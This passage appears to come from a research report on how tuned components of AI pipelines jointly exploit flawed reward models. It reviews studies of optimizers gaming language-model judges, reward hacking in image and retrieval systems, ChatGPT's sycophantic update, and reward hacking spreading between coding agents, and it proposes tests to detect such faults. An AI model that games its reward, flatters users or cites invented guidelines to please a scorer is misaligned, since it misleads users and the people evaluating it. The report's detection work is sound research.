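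In Banking77, the program assigns a bank customer's message to one of 77 categories, and only an exact match counts. In HoVer, it searches Wikipedia for the passages needed to check a claim. It can return up to 100 passages, and its score is the share of the needed passages that they include. In PAPILLON, it removes private details from a request, sends the redacted version to a stronger outside model, and uses the reply to write an answer. A language-model judge scores both the answer's quality and how much private information leaked.

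| Task | Model | Neither | Prompts only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | Llama 3.1 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Banking77 | Qwen3 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| HoVer | Llama 3.1 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| HoVer | Qwen3 | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| PAPILLON | Llama 3.1 | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| PAPILLON | Qwen3 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

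Combining prompt optimization with tuning gained 7.1 points on average, while the separate gains add up to 8.6, but individual results varied widely. With Llama on HoVer, the combination gained 8.8 points, although the separate gains add up to only 4.6. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a weak model produces few good attempts to learn from, and that better prompts help it produce more. With Qwen3 on the same task, each method worked well alone, and the combined gain was 8.2 points less than the sum of the separate gains.

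The combination scored below the better method alone in only one case, Qwen3 on PAPILLON, which is also the only task with a language-model judge. The drop is smaller than the variation between training runs. It is also not a sign of exploitation, because the same judge supplied the training reward and the test score, so an exploit would have raised the score. Because of this shared judge, Llama's higher score on PAPILLON doesn't prove that its answers improved.

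An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024), tried the reverse order, which is closer to putting a new prompt on a finished model. It fine-tuned three models on their own successful attempts, then searched for good worked examples to include in the prompts. The tasks were multi-step factual questions (HotPotQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and classifying iris flowers from measurements (Iris), all scored against known answers. One of the nine pairings of model and task produced too few successes to train on. In the other eight, doing both beat fine-tuning alone by 2.6 to 41.4 points. Doing both beat prompt optimization alone in only five of the eight, and scored up to 3.3 points lower in the other three.

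Soylu and colleagues tried prompt optimization and model tuning in different orders, and a strategy combining the two gave the best result in seven of the nine cases. They write that they don't yet understand why both steps matter.

These experiments are a weak test of exploitation because they score outputs against known answers. An exact-match score rises only when more answers are correct, and a confident tone can't make a wrong category correct. The proxy reward is therefore almost the same as the true reward, and stacking as defined in this report can hardly occur. A learned reward model, by contrast, also ranks wrong answers against one another, so prompts and weights can both raise its score by making wrong answers more appealing. Scores based on known answers are still imperfect, since HoVer's doesn't penalize a program for returning irrelevant passages, but they have far fewer errors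 that both optimizers could exploit.

The same caution applies to comparisons that favor prompt optimization over RL. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a language model read transcripts of a program's attempts, together with written feedback such as error messages, and propose better instructions. The search kept any set of instructions that did best on at least one problem, to avoid getting stuck refining a single idea. Across six tasks with Qwen3, the average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO reached only 48.9 despite using about six times as many attempts, though it did better on competition mathematics. These results show that prompts can be a powerful way to optimize a score, so optimizing them is risky if the score is unsound.

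### Prompts that exploit a judge

The clearest example of exploitation by a prompt is the production case mentioned earlier, which Wahi (2026) describes in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. A language-model judge's approval rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. The system had to decide whether each clause in a contract broke company policy, quote the offending text, and explain the problem. The judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's.

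The judge gave a lot of weight to particular terms. Through trial and error, the optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard preamble full of those terms. No one had given the optimizer any information about the preference, and the new prompt broke no rule.

The 80 percent figure may still be partly accurate. Wahi also describes this kind of judge rejecting a sound explanation because an expected phrase was missing. Some of the rejected explanations may therefore have been correct, and if so, the new wording made their scores more accurate. Either way, the optimizer had not improved the review of contracts. The evidence is also limited to single runs on small test sets, with fewer than 20 cases in each of the suites that scored explanations this way.

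In another of Wahi's cases, quality did fall. A data-processing bug had labeled contracts as compliant although they lacked mandatory tax clauses, so the system was marked wrong when it correctly flagged the missing clauses. The optimizer then raised the score by deleting the tax rules from the prompt. No second component was tuned, so the case shows how much prompt optimization alone can harm a system by fitting an error, but it doesn't show how errors combine.

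*PrefPO* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often optimized prompts game their scoring criteria. A language-model judge flagged 86 percent of the prompts produced by the TextGrad method as doing so, and 37 percent of those produced by PrefPO's own method. It also flagged 12.8 percent of the original prompts, including one that asked for startup ideas for developing regions and added that the response should be in English. It is evidently hard to tell a helpful clarification from an attempt to satisfy the scorer. The figures describe the prompts, so they don't measure how much worse the answers became.

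Prompt-based search doesn't necessarily find more exploits than RL. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) compared the two in simulations of real regulations with later amendments removed. A language model wrote plans to score as highly as possible under the rules. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets used "hidden-city" bookings, in which the traveler gets off at a stopover. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued. They then counted how many of the real amendments corresponded to loopholes the model had found.

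All the methods generated the same number of plans. Iterative prompting showed the model the growing list of rules but left its weights unchanged. Evolutionary search combined and altered earlier attempts.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
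| RL | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

RL found the most loopholes in the real regulations. Liu and colleagues explain that best-of-n and iterative prompting stay close to what the original model would write, while RL's weight updates keep moving the search into new areas. Evolutionary search found more loopholes than iterative prompting, but its plans were vaguer and less feasible. RL's advantage disappeared in the other two sets, where the researchers had planted the loopholes, so the study gives no general ranking of the methods. It also tested each method separately and used a simulator's score as the reward instead of a learned preference model. Its prompting methods searched for plans, not for a reusable instruction.

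### How far one instruction reaches

An instruction that the system adds to every request can affect every reply, while an exploit that a reranker picks out affects only one. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they tested OPRO, which searches for a single prompt for each type of task. One of the winning prompts for summarization included a request for "the advantages and disadvantages of this technique", which makes little sense for most texts. OPRO's prompts lowered performance on more than half of the task types.

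The way developers choose such an instruction also affects which errors it exploits. Suppose the reward model's score for any answer includes a random error with a standard deviation of one point, and the model also overvalues confident answers by 0.3 points. When a reranker picks the highest-scoring of sixteen equally good answers, that answer's random error averages about 1.8 points, so luck affects the choice more than confidence does. A prompt search instead compares average scores. Over 400 questions, the random errors mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$ points, while the bonus for confidence stays at 0.3 points, six times as large as the noise.

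Testing an instruction on more questions therefore protects against choosing instructions that score well by luck, but not against the reward model's systematic preferences, which it makes easier for the search to find. These preferences are also the errors most likely to matter when components are combined, because RL on the same reward model can teach the generator to satisfy them on new questions. The calculation assumes that random errors are independent across questions.

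Developers can at least read an instruction, which they can't do with a change to billions of weights. Anyone who opened Wahi's optimized prompt could have seen the standard preamble and removed it. A trained rewriter like the one Cheng and colleagues built is harder to check because it writes a new prompt for each request. They examined 500 of its rewrites and found recurring faults, such as narrowing a general request to a specific topic or ignoring text the user supplied.

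However, reading an instruction doesn't reliably reveal how it will affect a model. Agrawal and colleagues ran their optimizer in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. It added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions for GPT-5 Mini. On 30 competition mathematics problems, with five attempts at each, the success rate fell from 76 to 10 percent. The model ended most replies by copying the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of giving its answer. A reviewer might have found the trivia odd but probably wouldn't have predicted that failure.

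Prompts optimized for one generator can also work on another. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts for Qwen3 and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Prompts that exploit a reward model might transfer too, though the experiment did not test this. If they do, replacing the generator would not necessarily remove the exploit.

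### Rewriters and reward-tuned image models

Image generation offers the closest parallel to a rewriter and a generator that share a learned reward. Short requests such as "a cat in a garden" often produce dull pictures, so developers commonly use a language model to expand them. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) trained such a rewriter with RL, using one score from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, and another from a model trained on human ratings of photographs.

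The relevance part of that reward compares the image with the user's original request, which stops the rewriter from gaining by asking for something easier. If $s$ is the CLIP similarity, this part equals

$$\min(20s - 5.6,\ 0)$$

The similarity penalty disappears once the similarity reaches 0.28. Beyond that point, only a higher score from the aesthetic model can raise the reward, so all further optimization acts on that score, including any errors in it. A later system, *PromptEnhancer* (2025), instead trains its reward model on pairs of rewritten prompts and images, scored on 24 aspects of how well they match. A rewriter tuned on such a score could raise it by leaving out details that are hard to draw. PromptEnhancer's image model stays frozen while the rewriter is trained, so the experiment doesn't combine two tuned components.

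Image models tuned with RL also learn to exploit their rewards. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on HPS, a model of human preferences, and got images with garish colors that matched the prompts less well. Every reward they tried also led to distorted objects or duplicated limbs. They then tested HPS on 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with such faults. HPS scored the clean image higher in only 108 pairs, and an aesthetic model did so in only 84. Training a rewriter on either score would do little to discourage these faults, and might lead it to add phrases that make them more common.

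Putting an ordinary rewriter in front of a reward-tuned image model can lower even the proxy reward. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf language model to rephrase requests for the untuned Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and two RL-tuned models. GenEval checks whether the image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, and PickScore is another learned model of human preferences.

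| Image model | GenEval, original request | GenEval, rewritten | PickScore, original request | PickScore, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3, untuned | 0.58 | 0.63 | 22.30 | 22.34 |
| DiffusionNFT, RL-tuned | 0.88 | 0.77 | 23.63 | 23.21 |
| FlowGRPO, RL-tuned | 0.92 | 0.81 | 23.33 | 23.13 |

The rewriter helped the untuned model and hurt both tuned ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that RL had made the tuned models depend on the wording style used in training. A developer who had tested the rewriter only on the untuned model would have expected it to help the tuned models too.

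The drop in GenEval suggests a real loss, because more of the images failed to match the requested objects or their arrangement. The drop in PickScore alone could have meant that the rewriter had canceled an exploit. Without human ratings of the same images, we can't tell how much of each drop was a loss of quality. The rewriter wasn't trained on these rewards, so the experiment shows a mismatch between components rather than two optimizers exploiting the same error.

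Wang and colleagues then trained a rewriter and an image model together on the same rewards. For each request, the system generates some images from the original wording and others from rewritten versions, then compares the scores of all the images. The image model learns from every image, while the rewriter learns only from images made from its rewrites. Including the original wording prevents the image model from depending on the rewriter.

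Together, the rewriter and the image model reached 0.97 on GenEval and 24.05 on PickScore, higher than any model in the table, and training them took less than half as many images as training the image model alone. A shared reward can therefore remove the mismatch that the off-the-shelf rewriter caused. But GenEval and PickScore were among the training rewards, so the higher PickScore could come from better images or from the rewriter and the image model both learning to exploit PickScore's errors.

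## What happens when a whole pipeline is trained on one shared reward?

PromptRL trained two components together, but the fullest experiments on joint training use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system looks up documents before it answers. A rewriter turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine finds documents, a selector keeps the useful ones, and a generator writes an answer from them. Unlike the ibuprofen assistant's reranker, the selector chooses among documents before any answer exists. Sparrow's reranker chose among finished replies, some written from different search results.

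### Three components trained on one score

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a rewriter, a selector and a generator together. Their system, MMOA-RAG, uses a single Llama 3 8B model for all three roles, with a different prompt for each. The search engine stays fixed.

For each training question, the rewriter writes one or more sub-questions, and the search engine returns ten documents in total. The selector lists the numbers of the documents to keep, and the generator writes a short answer. The system compares this answer with a reference answer and gives the resulting score to all three components as their reward.

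The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Cyril Ramaphosa" and the system answers "President Cyril Ramaphosa", those shares are two thirds and one, so F1 is 0.8.

The training algorithm is a multi-agent version of PPO that treats each role as an agent. When the reward exceeds the value model's prediction, training makes that role's output more probable. Each role loses some reward for breaking simple rules, such as writing more than four sub-questions or repeating a document number. Each role also has a KL penalty, and all three use the same coefficient, so the penalties limit their combined KL divergence.

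The table gives F1 scores before and after joint RL for the full system and two smaller ones. Before joint RL, the systems had already learned their roles from examples. Questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from several documents, while those in AmbigQA usually require only one document.

| Components | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter, selector, generator | 44.7 → 48.3 | 43.0 → 46.4 | 46.7 → 48.6 |
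| Selector, generator | 43.1 → 47.1 | 42.4 → 45.3 | 45.8 → 47.2 |
| Rewriter, generator | 45.0 → 47.9 | 42.9 → 46.2 | 45.3 → 47.5 |

Joint training improved every system, and the full system did best on all three datasets, beating the best competing method on each by 1.8 to 2.7 points. But the selector contributed little. After joint training, the system without it scored only 0.4 points lower on HotpotQA and 0.2 lower on 2WikiMultihopQA, and differences that small could easily be chance.

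Chen and colleagues also froze one component at a time while they trained the other two. Training all three worked best, and freezing the selector reduced performance the least. They suggest that the generator had learned to ignore unhelpful documents, so the selector mattered less. On AmbigQA, freezing the generator reduced performance the most. They didn't test training only one component, so these results aren't enough to calculate an interaction term.

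Some of the gain may depend on the search engine used in training. With either of two other search engines, MMOA-RAG's lead over the best competitor shrank to between 0.3 and 1.4 points. However, both also improved the untrained system's answers, which may have left less for training to improve.

### How trained components adapt to each other

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (Song, Long and Chang, 2026) reports an experiment that does allow an interaction term to be estimated. The system, CoRAG, trains two separate models, a document reranker and a generator. The reward is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. All training questions came from the PopQA dataset. After joint training, the researchers put the original version of each component back to see what changed. They also trained a generator alone.

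| Reranker | Generator | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.83 | 63.21 | 74.97 | 49.72 |
| Jointly trained | Original | 66.26 | 62.46 | 75.00 | 50.00 |
| Original | Jointly trained | 70.12 | 69.77 | 80.76 | 56.05 |
| Jointly trained | Jointly trained | 71.26 | 72.49 | 81.00 | 58.26 |
| Original | Trained alone | 66.54 | 63.37 | 76.25 | 51.53 |

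The interaction term is positive on all four datasets: 0.7 points on PopQA, 3.5 on Natural Questions, 0.2 on TriviaQA and 1.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The values for PopQA and TriviaQA are small enough to be noise. The other two are harder to attribute to noise and suggest that joint training produced a reranker and a generator that suit each other. Diminishing returns would have made the terms negative.

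Most of the improvement came from the generator. Even with the original reranker, the jointly trained generator beat the one trained alone by 3.6 to 6.4 points. Song and colleagues suggest that training the reranker is less effective when the generator can answer well from badly ranked documents, because the reward then depends less on the ranking. In support of this, CoRAG's generator lost only 0.4 points on Natural Questions when the documents were shuffled, while the generator from an earlier system, InstructRAG, lost 3.0.

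Components can also become dependent on each other. In PromptRL, Wang and colleagues generated eight images per request during training, two of them from the user's original wording. Tested without the rewriter, the resulting image model scored 0.94 on GenEval, compared with 0.83 when all eight training images came from rewritten prompts and 0.77 when one came from the original. The rewriter soon produced wordings that suited the image model better, so the single original nearly always lost the comparison and the image model learned little from it. A developer who later removed or replaced the rewriter would have a weaker image model than the combined system's score suggested.

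### What would change with a learned reward

MMOA-RAG and CoRAG score answers against references, so they are weak tests of reward exploitation, like most of the mmGRPO experiments. A learned reward model normally has no reference answer, so the components could together raise the score by changing the answer's wording and tone and making it look better supported, without making it more accurate.

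CoRAG's evaluation hints at the difference. Song and colleagues gave four language models the correct answers to PopQA questions and had each one judge whether the system's answer matched any of them.

| Scorer | InstructRAG | CoRAG | CoRAG's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contains the reference | 66.19 | 71.26 | 5.07 |
| GPT-4o | 60.83 | 65.90 | 5.07 |
| DeepSeek | 59.69 | 64.26 | 4.57 |
| Qwen | 60.69 | 66.12 | 5.43 |
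| Llama 3 8B | 75.63 | 89.21 | 13.58 |

The first row uses the same rule as CoRAG's training reward. A generator could exploit that rule by listing several possible names, but CoRAG's lead was almost the same when GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen judged the answers, so its improvement looks real. The Llama judge, however, accepted 89 percent of CoRAG's answers, compared with about 65 percent for the other three. If it had supplied the training reward, many answers that the other judges rejected would have counted as successes.

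Song and colleagues attribute the high score to CoRAG's generator being a tuned version of Llama. That can't be the whole explanation, because RetRobust, another system built on the same model, got only 25.5 percent from the Llama judge and 54.9 percent from GPT-4o.

PromptRL trained a rewriter and an image model together on a learned reward, PickScore. Adding the trained rewriter to the trained image model raised PickScore from 24.01 to 24.05. It also raised two scores that weren't used in training: HPS, from 31.79 to 32.03, and UnifiedReward, from 3.38 to 3.44. This is some evidence that the rewriter wasn't exploiting an error found only in PickScore. But all three scores come from learned models that may share errors, and HPS is known to miss distorted objects and duplicated limbs.

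### Exploits that need more than one component

Some exploits work only when two components both contribute to them. The joint-training experiments above didn't measure the exploits below, so the examples and their numbers are invented.

Suppose the rewriter turns the ibuprofen question into "What is ibuprofen used for?" and the generator answers that correctly. A reward model given only the rewritten question scores the answer 0.9, compared with 0.6 for a careful answer to the original question, but the user learns nothing about the tablets. The rewriter gets the higher reward only because the generator handles easy questions better than hard ones.

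This exploit would gain little in MMOA-RAG, because its selector and generator still see the original question, and the reference answer is for that question. PromptRL is more vulnerable because its reward formula, as written, scores each image against the prompt that produced it. But its GenEval score of 0.97 suggests the rewriter dropped few of the requested objects.

A selector and a generator can together make a false answer look well supported. For example, a reward model might check whether the documents support the answer. The selector can supply balanced documents or one-sided ones, such as pages that mention only that most adults can take ibuprofen safely. The generator can give a careful answer or a flat "yes".

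| Documents | Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Careful | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| One-sided | Careful | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Balanced | Flat "yes" | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| One-sided | Flat "yes" | 0.9 | 0.1 |

One-sided documents and a flat "yes" each lower the proxy reward on their own, but together they raise it from 0.6 to 0.9. A developer who started with balanced documents and careful answers and tuned only one component would not find this exploit. Joint training might, depending on how common each behavior is at the start. One-sided documents raise the average reward only if the generator says a flat "yes" more than one time in seven, and the flat "yes" raises it only if more than three in seven sets of documents are one-sided. Training makes both behaviors rarer if both start below these thresholds, but they reinforce each other if both start above them.

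A generator can also learn which replies its reranker scores highly. Suppose one reply in ten cites an invented guideline, and the reranker always ranks such replies highest. Best-of-16 sampling then returns a reply with an invented guideline 81 percent of the time. If training rewards the generator only for the reply that the reranker returns, the generator can get most of the benefit of the exploit even though nine tenths of its replies cite no invented guideline. A test of single replies would find the fault only 10 percent of the time.

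The number of possible combinations grows quickly in larger systems. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that a system with $T$ tools has at least

$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

separate aspects of quality, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, three tools have at least six aspects and ten tools have at least 55. They prove that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects that the evaluation covers falls toward zero.

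The proof assumes that each aspect needs its own spending, but one good check of the final answer can cover many aspects. It also doesn't estimate how much harm a typical pair of components does. An assistant with three tuned components has only three pairs, so a developer can test them all.

### Which component earned the reward?

A shared reward doesn't show which component caused an improvement. Every component receives the same score, so if a useless rewrite happens to come before an excellent answer, training makes both more likely. Averaging over many attempts reduces the effect of such coincidences, but slowly. Suppose one rewrite is better than another by 0.1 points, and the scores of the generator's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. Measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.05 takes 200 answers to each rewrite.

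When a gain depends on a combination of components, even unlimited data can't determine how much of it to credit to each one. On Natural Questions, adding CoRAG's trained reranker lowered accuracy by 0.75 points with the original generator but raised it by 2.72 points with the trained generator. Both figures are valid measures of the reranker's contribution, and they differ because the reranker and generator interact.

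One partial solution is to measure an intermediate step directly. In *SmartRAG* (2024), Gao, Li and colleagues trained one model to decide whether to search, write the query and answer the question. The reward combined exact match and F1, minus 0.2 for each search. When they replaced the trained queries with the users' original questions, F1 on PopQA fell from 45.95 to 42.98, and the share of search results that contained the right answer fell from 52.6 to 50.5 percent. The search results don't depend on the generator, so the second drop shows that training had improved the queries. Restoring the generator from before RL instead lowered F1 to 43.87 and left the search results unchanged.

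*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each component its own learned reward. To train a selector's reward model, for example, Optimas runs the system up to the selector and draws two selections. It then runs the rest of the system several times from each selection and averages the final scores. The selection with the higher average becomes the preferred item in a training pair. The reward model learns from many such pairs, much as an ordinary reward model learns from human choices. As the system changes, Optimas collects new pairs to keep these local rewards up to date.

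Optimas beat the best competing method by an average of 11.9 percent across five systems, with tasks ranging from product recommendation to programming. Given two outputs from a component, its local rewards ranked the one that led to a better final score higher 78 percent of the time. GPT-4o, given twenty examples, chose correctly 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

More accurate credit doesn't correct errors in the final score, though. Wu and colleagues found that one local reward had learned to favor short outputs because the final score was F1, which penalizes extra words. The optimized prompt then explicitly limited the component's output length. That is fairly harmless when the task calls for a name or a date, but if the final score came from a reward model that overvalued confidence, the local rewards would learn to favor whatever led to confident answers.

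Optimas changes one component at a time and keeps a change only if it improves the final score on a validation set. In the example with one-sided documents, it would therefore reject either step toward the exploit if it started from balanced documents and careful answers. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method reaches a point that no change to a single component can improve. However, the same rule could make it miss a real improvement that requires two changes at once.

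### Separate improvements that did harm together

Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination, as happened with ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. The changes "looked beneficial individually", but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

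Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward gives flattery −1 point and two proposed new rewards each give it +2. If a developer adds either new reward with 20 percent of the total weight, flattery scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4. Training still discourages flattery, so each new reward passes when tested alone. If the developer adds both at 20 percent each, flattery scores 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2, and training encourages it.

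OpenAI's standard checks didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The case only partly resembles the three-component assistant. Most of the changes affected how OpenAI trained one generator, and the suspected cause was a new reward that diluted the old one, whereas the assistant's components all share one reward. Memory is the closest thing to a second component because, like a rewriter, it adds information to the model's input. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for the separate changes, so outsiders can't calculate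 how much of the harm came from combining them.

Before the full withdrawal, OpenAI changed the system prompt, and it credits that change with reducing much of the harm. A change to the input can therefore partly counteract a fault that training has put into the generator. But people wrote this prompt to fix a known problem, and a prompt search that used the flawed reward would not have been directed at that problem.

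### Feedback loops between a writer and a judge

A generator can exploit a judge without training if the two exchange drafts and feedback. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one language model play both roles. The model graded a college application essay on a ten-point scale, suggested improvements and rewrote the essay, repeating this five times. The researchers used 23 human-written essays, and three human annotators graded each version by the same criteria.

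With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving in the human ratings. With GPT-4, the gap between judge and human scores was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the end. Both models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may differ today.

A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so using the same model for both roles wasn't enough to cause the problem. The gap between the original judge's scores and the human raters' scores was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap wasn't statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest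 that a shared history leads the two roles to misread the grading criteria in the same way.

In the ibuprofen assistant, the reranker would normally receive only the question and the finished replies, much like the second judge. That separation offers less protection than it did in the essay experiment, because the rewriter and generator have already learned during tuning what the reward model scores highly and can exploit its errors without access to its comments.

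Repeated optimization can also exploit automatic scores. An early version of the work in *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, studied agents that repeatedly revise a program and measure the result. On KernelBench, where the task is to speed up code for graphics processors, 73.8 percent of the optimizations raised the measured score without improving performance on the real task. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8 percent. These rates don't separate the effects of different components.

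Exploits can also move between components. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that a way of cheating that one coding agent had learned in training could spread through shared plans and code to agents that had not learned it.

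## How can compounded overoptimization be detected?

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update without testing for that fault, which several changes may have produced together. In an assistant with three tuned components, an experimenter can look for faults like this directly by running all eight combinations of tuned and untuned components on the same questions and comparing the answers. The experimenter scores each final answer with the shared reward model and with a measure that was not used in tuning.

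No published study appears to have tested all eight combinations of a rewriter, a generator and a reranker that share a learned reward. The closest studies tested two components, or scored answers against known references.

### Running the eight combinations

For the ibuprofen assistant, the experiment could go as follows:

1. The experimenter sets aside several hundred questions that no component met during tuning.
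2. The untuned and tuned rewriters each rewrite every question.
3. The untuned and tuned generators each write sixteen answers to both rewritten versions, which gives four pools of answers per question.
4. From each pool, the experimenter takes one answer at random and the answer with the highest proxy score. The random answer stands for the system without reranking, so the four pools supply all eight combinations.
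5. The reward model and the independent raters score all eight answers against the user's original question.

Scoring against the original question prevents a tuned rewriter from gaining credit by making the question easier.

The untuned rewriter in the comparison should still rewrite the question. In PromptRL, an off-the-shelf rewriter not tuned on the rewards lowered the scores of RL-tuned image models. An experimenter who compared a tuned rewriter with no rewriter could mistake that kind of mismatch between rewriter and generator for reward exploitation. Adding a version that passes the question on unchanged would separate the two effects, but it would also add four combinations to test.

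### Calculating the interaction terms

Let $J(0)$ be the average score with nothing tuned, $J(1)$ and $J(2)$ the averages with one component tuned, and $J(12)$ the average with both. The two-way interaction term is

$$I_{12} = J(12) - J(1) - J(2) + J(0)$$

It is zero when the separate gains simply add up. The three-way term is

$$I_{123} = J(123) - J(12) - J(13) - J(23) + J(1) + J(2) + J(3) - J(0)$$

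This equals the interaction between two components when the third is tuned, minus their interaction when it is untuned.

The five-answer system worked out earlier from Wahi's values gives all eight averages. For the generator and reranker, the true-reward interaction is 0.352 − 0.659 − 0.680 + 0.309, or about −0.68. The other terms follow in the same way:

| Components | Interaction in true reward | Interaction in proxy reward |
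|---|---|---|
| Rewriter and generator | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Rewriter and reranker | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Generator and reranker | −0.68 | −0.29 |
| All three (three-way term) | +0.15 | +0.03 |

The proxy score does not reveal the damage. It rises from 0.300 to 0.749 with the tuned generator, and to 0.934 when the reranker is added. Its interaction term is negative, but ordinary diminishing returns would also make it negative. Adding the two separate gains to the starting value gives 1.225, and no answer in this system can score above 1, so the term would be −0.225 or lower even with a perfect proxy.

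The system with all three components tuned has the lowest true reward of the eight, at 0.277. The three-way term is positive only because the single effects and two-way terms together predict an even lower reward, 0.12. Tuning the rewriter had already done some of the harm, so tuning the generator and reranker added less.

The size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, also depends on the scale used to measure success. In the earlier example with a faultless reward model, the share of right answers was 50 percent with neither component, 75 percent with either one, and 93.75 percent with both. The interaction is −6.25 percentage points, but +0.51 in log odds. Before interpreting the interaction, the experimenter should check whether the combination has a lower success rate than its better component, because the answer is the same on both scales.

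### Separate or sequential tuning

A component tuned alone can differ from one tuned with the others in place. In the five-answer system, the prompt search would choose a different instruction with the reranker in place than without it. An experiment on separately tuned components would therefore test a different rewriter from the one a team would release after tuning the components in sequence.

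Separate tuning shows what happens when different teams improve their own parts and someone combines the results, which is the risk that the GPT-4o case illustrates. Sequential or joint tuning shows how the finished system behaves, but switching off one component then leaves the others adapted to a component that is missing. When PromptRL's image model had trained entirely on rewritten prompts, it scored only 0.83 without its rewriter. Such a low score is weak evidence of how well the component could have done if its developers had tuned it to work alone.

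### Testing more than one strength

Testing each component at only one "tuned" setting can mislead. The table below extends the five-answer calculation to weaker training and smaller pools. Training strength is the number that multiplies the proxy reward in the exponent, and the entries are true rewards.

| Training strength | No reranking | Best-of-2 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.309 | 0.477 | 0.680 |
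| 2 | 0.513 | 0.643 | 0.553 |
| 5 | 0.659 | 0.631 | 0.352 |

At strength 2 with best-of-2, the interaction is only −0.04, so an experimenter who tried only that setting would conclude that the components work well together. At strength 5 with best-of-8, the interaction is −0.68. Neither test alone would show that the untuned generator with best-of-8 is the best system in the table.

Saved checkpoints make it easy to vary the amount of RL, since one training run supplies a generator for every stage. Varying the number of candidates is even easier. If raters have judged all sixteen answers in a pool, the experimenter can calculate the expected result of best-of-4 without generating anything new. The answer with the highest proxy score wins whenever it is among the four randomly chosen candidates, which happens 25 percent of the time. The runner-up wins 20 percent of the time and the third-ranked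 answer 16 percent. The expected best-of-4 rating is the average of all sixteen ratings, weighted by each answer's chance of winning. The same ratings can be used for every pool size up to sixteen, although rating whole pools takes more work than rating only the winners.

### Who rates the answers

Raters should not know which combination produced an answer, and they should see the answers in random order. Otherwise, a rater who expects the full system to do best may grade it generously. But hiding the source doesn't remove errors that raters share with the reward model. GopherCite's raters accepted "wings" as a supported answer to what drinking Red Bull gives you. A layperson may prefer a flat "yes" as the answer to the ibuprofen question for the same reason the training data's annotators did, so a pharmacist should check at least some of the answers.

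### How many ratings are needed

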